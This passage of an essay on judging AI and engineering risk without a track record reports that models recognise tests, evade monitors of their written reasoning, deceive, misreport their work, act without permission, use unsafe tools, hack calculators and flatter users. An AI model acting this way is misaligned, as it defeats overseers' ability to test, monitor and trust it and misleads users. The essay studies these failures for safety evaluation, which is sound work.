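The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

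A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. In two groups of alignment tests, 62 and 76 per cent of the samples contained reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or judging the model. The figure was 0.12 per cent in real conversations and close to that in simulated ones. This reasoning also seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation.

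These measurements show that the model can now distinguish conventional tests from ordinary use, but not how much better GPT-5.2 behaved because it recognised the tests. The problem is growing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

The simulation has a related weakness, because the grading model often relies on the same written reasoning to detect dishonesty. For example, it counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. A model that stopped writing such thoughts down would appear to have improved. The comparison after release would miss the same cases, because it uses the same grading instructions. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its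 written reasoning.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

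That result is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking in tests using WildChat conversations, at about the rate seen in real use. The old conversations contained no examples of it, so the behaviour came from the new model and its tools. But the forecasting errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no such work.

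Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Everyday conversations may therefore help predict how models behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common, minor faults may largely determine both rankings, in which case neither ranking is good evidence about rare and serious failures.

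### Rare failures and changes in use

However realistic the simulation, it can find a failure only if the failure occurs in the sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a chatbot fails in a particular way once in 10 million conversations, testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that failure. The same arithmetic sets the number of failure-free hours for an aircraft. Yet a service that handled a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures on average. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

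Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for the oversampling, much as Hilton and colleagues did with rare tokens. This could detect rarer misbehaviour, but only if the researchers know roughly which conversations are likely to cause it.

The method also depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one. It needs no record of the new model's behaviour, because the model itself writes the replies, but it uses records of past use to choose the situations the model will face. In Simon's terms, the developer tests the new model's real inner environment in a copy of an earlier outer environment.

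A new tool, a major news event or a more capable model can change what people ask for. In the study, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than from one release to the next. The researchers therefore suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which would reduce the effect of gradual changes but would not help with an entirely new use. If a company gave a chatbot control of users' bank accounts for the first time, no earlier conversation would show what it did with them.

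The GPT-4o update involved a slower change of this kind. OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. A replay of recent conversations would have included many such requests, and could have exposed the flattery if the audit or the grading model classified flattery as misbehaviour.

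### Two judgements in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

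Part of the difficulty was a conflict between keeping a model within its instructions and having it continue working when it meets an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that developers want both. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In tests, it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most respects but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

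OpenAI did not need to know exactly how often GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive people, because knowing that it was clearly worse than the previous model was enough to make a decision. A bad test result is also more convincing than a good one if models behave better when they suspect a test. A model that still misbehaves will probably do so in use as well, unless the test is unusually provocative. But nobody can check the prediction, because the public never used the model, so any track record of such forecasts will consist mostly of models that passed.

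The second judgement concerned Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The report based this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the claim that the current ones were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October.

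Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review, but METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

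An argument from limited capabilities requires only that a model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried. Developers do not have to predict how the model will choose to behave, so the argument can hold even if the model has recognised every alignment test. But they have to make the argument again for each more capable model, and it fails if they underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic's report lists such underestimation among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

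## How to act on a design that has no track record

Anthropic and METR had to judge the risk from new models without a long record of how those models behaved in use. Forecasters have argued for decades about how to reason without one. Some look for similar past cases, even rough ones, while others reason from causes. Many engineers rely less on the forecast and try to limit the damage if it is wrong.

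### The case for the outside view

Kahneman's main argument for the outside view is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. He points out in McKinsey Quarterly that a plan can fail in many ways, most too improbable to anticipate, but that something probably will go wrong in a big project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has 50 independent ways to fail, each with a 2 per cent chance. A planner can reasonably dismiss any one of them, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The record of past projects includes the effects of such failures even if nobody listed them.

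A well-chosen reference class gives a rough starting figure, which the forecaster then adjusts. Someone guessing a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, then raise the guess if they learn that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. Kahneman does not use his curriculum team as evidence for this method, because he thinks the outside forecast for that project was so accurate only by luck.

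The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to AI in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, and counting how many came true. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that an outside view is hard to adopt, because ignoring the special features of a case "can appear irresponsible".

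Flyvbjerg (2003) argues in *Delusions of Success* that people sometimes deliberately "cook" optimistic forecasts to get a venture started. Comparing a forecast with past outcomes helps in these cases too, because the comparison does not depend on the planner's honesty.

Another article in McKinsey Quarterly argues that even EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner, could have used a reference class. EMI knew little about selling medical equipment, and competitors with better distribution overtook it. EMI might have foreseen this from the record of other firms entering unfamiliar markets, but it could not have used that record to predict whether the scanner would produce a clear picture.

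### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar tasks. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. The next essay can be predicted from the earlier ones because it is a similar task.

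He argues that AI capable of improving itself comes from no such barrel, so each forecaster picks a different reference class and gets a different answer:

| Reference class | What it suggests about self-improving AI |
|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing dramatic will happen |
| The start of farming and of industry | The whole economy will grow much faster |
| The origin of life and of human design | Expecting things to go on much as before will prove far too cautious |

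Hanson preferred the second class. Farming populations had doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubled about every 15. He extrapolated from such figures to a next stage in which the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew enough to give so precise a figure. He called the argument over classes "reference class tennis" and suspected that people often choose a class because it supports what they already believe.

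For such cases he recommends a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster works through the causes but draws only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favours one side. Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well tested a forecaster's concepts are. In his view, people can invent a new mechanism for almost anything, so they should first show that the mechanism explains familiar cases.

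The experiments on students support using the outside view for essays, but not for inventions. *Taboo “Outside View”* criticizes people for using the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify much looser comparisons. But Yudkowsky offers no comparable record of successes for the weak inside view, so the evidence does not show which method works better on something new.

*The Outside View isn't magic* separates errors from an incomplete model, which tend to shrink as people test it on more cases, from errors due to optimism, which persist. This distinction makes part of the dispute easier to resolve. A forecaster can't refine a model on past cases of a machine that is the first of its kind, but can still check for optimism by looking at how earlier forecasts by the same people or profession turned out. Given the record of other new launch vehicles, that check would have cast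 doubt on NASA's early estimates of the Shuttle's risk.

### Combining several forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser writes in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) that an outside view works best when the causes in past cases resemble those in the new one. An inside view works best when people understand the causes well and know of few similar cases. When people have neither similar cases nor a good understanding of the causes, Muehlhauser thinks the right method is still open to debate.

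He proposes using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result if a known mechanism makes this case different. In his example, a visitor to San Francisco chooses a restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. Before dinner, the visitor eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the reviews reflect this effect, so the visitor should lower the forecast of how good the meal will be.

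Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view is less secure. For decades, processors had carried out a single sequence of instructions ever faster, and an outside view would have predicted that this would continue. The speedup stopped in about 2004 because the chips used too much energy and produced too much heat. After a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher checked the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps. They had listed the main obstacles well in advance and included a warning that progress might hit a wall between 2003 and 2005. But he found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still contained speeds that proved far too high. The industry described those speeds as targets, so they are hard to score as forecasts.

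### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler uses a method he calls exploratory engineering to study machines that nobody can yet make. He asks only whether known physical laws permit them, and avoids forecasting what people will build. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), he applied the method to machines that would build products molecule by molecule.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on spaceflight, published from 1903, is an early example of this kind of reasoning. His equation for a rocket in empty space is

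gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket must be able to add roughly 9.4 kilometres a second to its speed, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start with about 8.5 times its final mass. If the exhaust reached only 3.5 kilometres a second, the ratio would be about 15, which is still feasible for a rocket that drops its empty tanks on the way. The conclusion that people could reach orbit therefore holds even if the estimate of the engine's performance is far off. The rocket equation can't be used to predict when anyone would build such a rocket, what it would cost or how often it would explode.

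An ordinary manufacturer cannot make such generous allowances, because a competitor would sell something lighter or cheaper. An exploratory engineer has no product to sell, so he can give up performance for certainty. He also needs only one design that would work, so he can choose the one easiest to analyse. Someone who must judge whether a particular aircraft or language model is safe cannot choose an easier design.

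Large allowances still give little protection against a process that the model leaves out. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the molecular "fingers" in machines like Drexler's would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms in the right place. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing systems might work.

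### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, many others depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the case of the 787 battery, another nail test in a hotter battery would have cost Boeing very little in 2006, but by 2013 the same weakness had grounded the whole fleet.

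A strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid anything new until its makers prove that it will do no harm. A design without a track record could hardly ever meet this standard, since some of the proof can come only from use. The Rio Declaration, an international statement of 1992, sets out a milder version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection where serious damage threatens.

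Collingridge preferred to keep decisions easy to correct, so he recommended small steps, flexible designs and quick learning, and advised against technologies that do not allow them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town can use a new power station design to build one large station for £100 million or ten small ones for £12 million each, starting with one and watching it for a year. If the design works, the small stations cost £20 million more. If the first year reveals a fatal flaw, the town loses £12 million instead of £100 million. Building small is cheaper on average if the chance of such a flaw is above about 19 per cent.

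The method works only if people can survive the first failure and undo it. If the first nuclear bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody could have corrected the design afterwards, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. For such decisions people need strong evidence beforehand, but they can often still divide the work into steps. Los Alamos could have measured how readily nitrogen fuses before the first test instead of several years after it.

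### Margins, second arguments and scale tests

A safety margin protects against errors in the size of a known effect. An airliner's structure, for example, generally has to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. It will therefore survive if the load is 20 per cent higher than calculated and the metal 10 per cent weaker, since together these errors require a margin of only 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. But making the Millennium Bridge 50 per cent stronger would not have stopped footsteps from amplifying its sway, an effect its designers had not considered. People can also misjudge a margin by counting what is left after unexpected damage as part of it, as NASA officials did with the Shuttle's partly eroded seals.

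A second argument exposes a mistake in the first if it does not contain the same mistake. The philosophical paper *Triangulation, Incommensurability, and Conditionalization* finds that, under plausible conditions, agreement between studies with entirely different assumptions should raise confidence in their conclusion, although some critics see no value in such agreement. Different methods may still share a hidden limitation, as the wind tunnels used for the Shuttle did.

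Scale tests reveal effects that the designer has not thought of, as long as those effects also occur in the scale model, but they can miss effects that grow with size. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the cross-section, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A small model of a bridge may therefore stand while the full-sized bridge collapses. Engineers can correct for this because they know how the stress changes with size. Developers of language models have no equally reliable law for how performance on most tasks changes with size, which is why they can use small models to predict a large model's loss better than its abilities.

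### Imagining the failure in advance

In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who promoted the method, wanted to make it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan their colleagues supported. A premortem can help a team notice what its model of the project omits.

The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific episodes, for an outcome described to them as certain. Whether the outcome lay in the past or the future mattered less. Klein later cited this study as showing that the technique makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but longer explanations are not necessarily correct. In a 2010 experiment by Klein and two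 colleagues, 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it more than ordinary criticism did. Reducing confidence may be useful with an overconfident team, but it does not show that the participants found the plan's real faults.

A premortem is also limited by what its participants can imagine. A premortem might have helped Arup if someone on the team had heard of the Japanese footbridge. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers so much that they probably would not have thought of it in a premortem.

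### Staged release and recorded forecasts

Staged release exposes a few people to a system before many depend on it. It can catch errors of any kind, including ones nobody has imagined, if they appear at the smaller scale and somebody recognises them. Keeping crowds on the Millennium Bridge below the number that made it sway could have hidden the problem. OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update failed to expose the model's flattery as a fault because the users liked it.

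AI companies also tie precautions to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people develop biological weapons. Developers promise to tighten security for the weights and add safeguards on use as a model approaches a threshold. This works only if tests detect the ability in time.

Recording a forecast before the outcome, as OpenAI did for some kinds of misbehaviour, stops people from revising their memory of what they expected. It also gradually builds a track record for the forecasting method, even when each system is new. The argument over processor speeds would have been easier to settle if the industry had published probabilities alongside its targets. But recording a forecast does not prevent the first failure. Scoring forecasts also takes many outcomes, so it works well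 for common faults but badly for rare disasters such as the loss of a Shuttle.

### Amodei's proposal for testing and waiting

Several of these practices appear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for American legislation that Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November 2026. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release or even the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

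He also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. He fears a chain of models that build their successors without human understanding, in which a fault could pass from one model to the next before anyone noticed. A wait gives people time to observe the new model first. Suppose its developers run 10,000 sessions a day for 90 days. If a particular failure appears in none of the 900,000 sessions, they can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 300,000 such sessions. They would learn little about rarer failures, or about behaviour the model hides.

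Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the wait but considers it far too short. Using a model, his group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, though he stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries about enforcement because companies already test their models and could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much.

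David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted smaller companies or less capable models (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). How strong Sacks's objection is therefore depends largely on where a law draws that line. A high threshold would spare small firms, but the law would then not cover any risks from their models.

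Sacks had made another objection in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the prospect of lawsuits already gives them a reason to. He also disputed METR's independence because he said METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm, but thinks liability alone is not enough and that only a law can bind every company.

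The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a waiting period and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But the waiting period was 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone.
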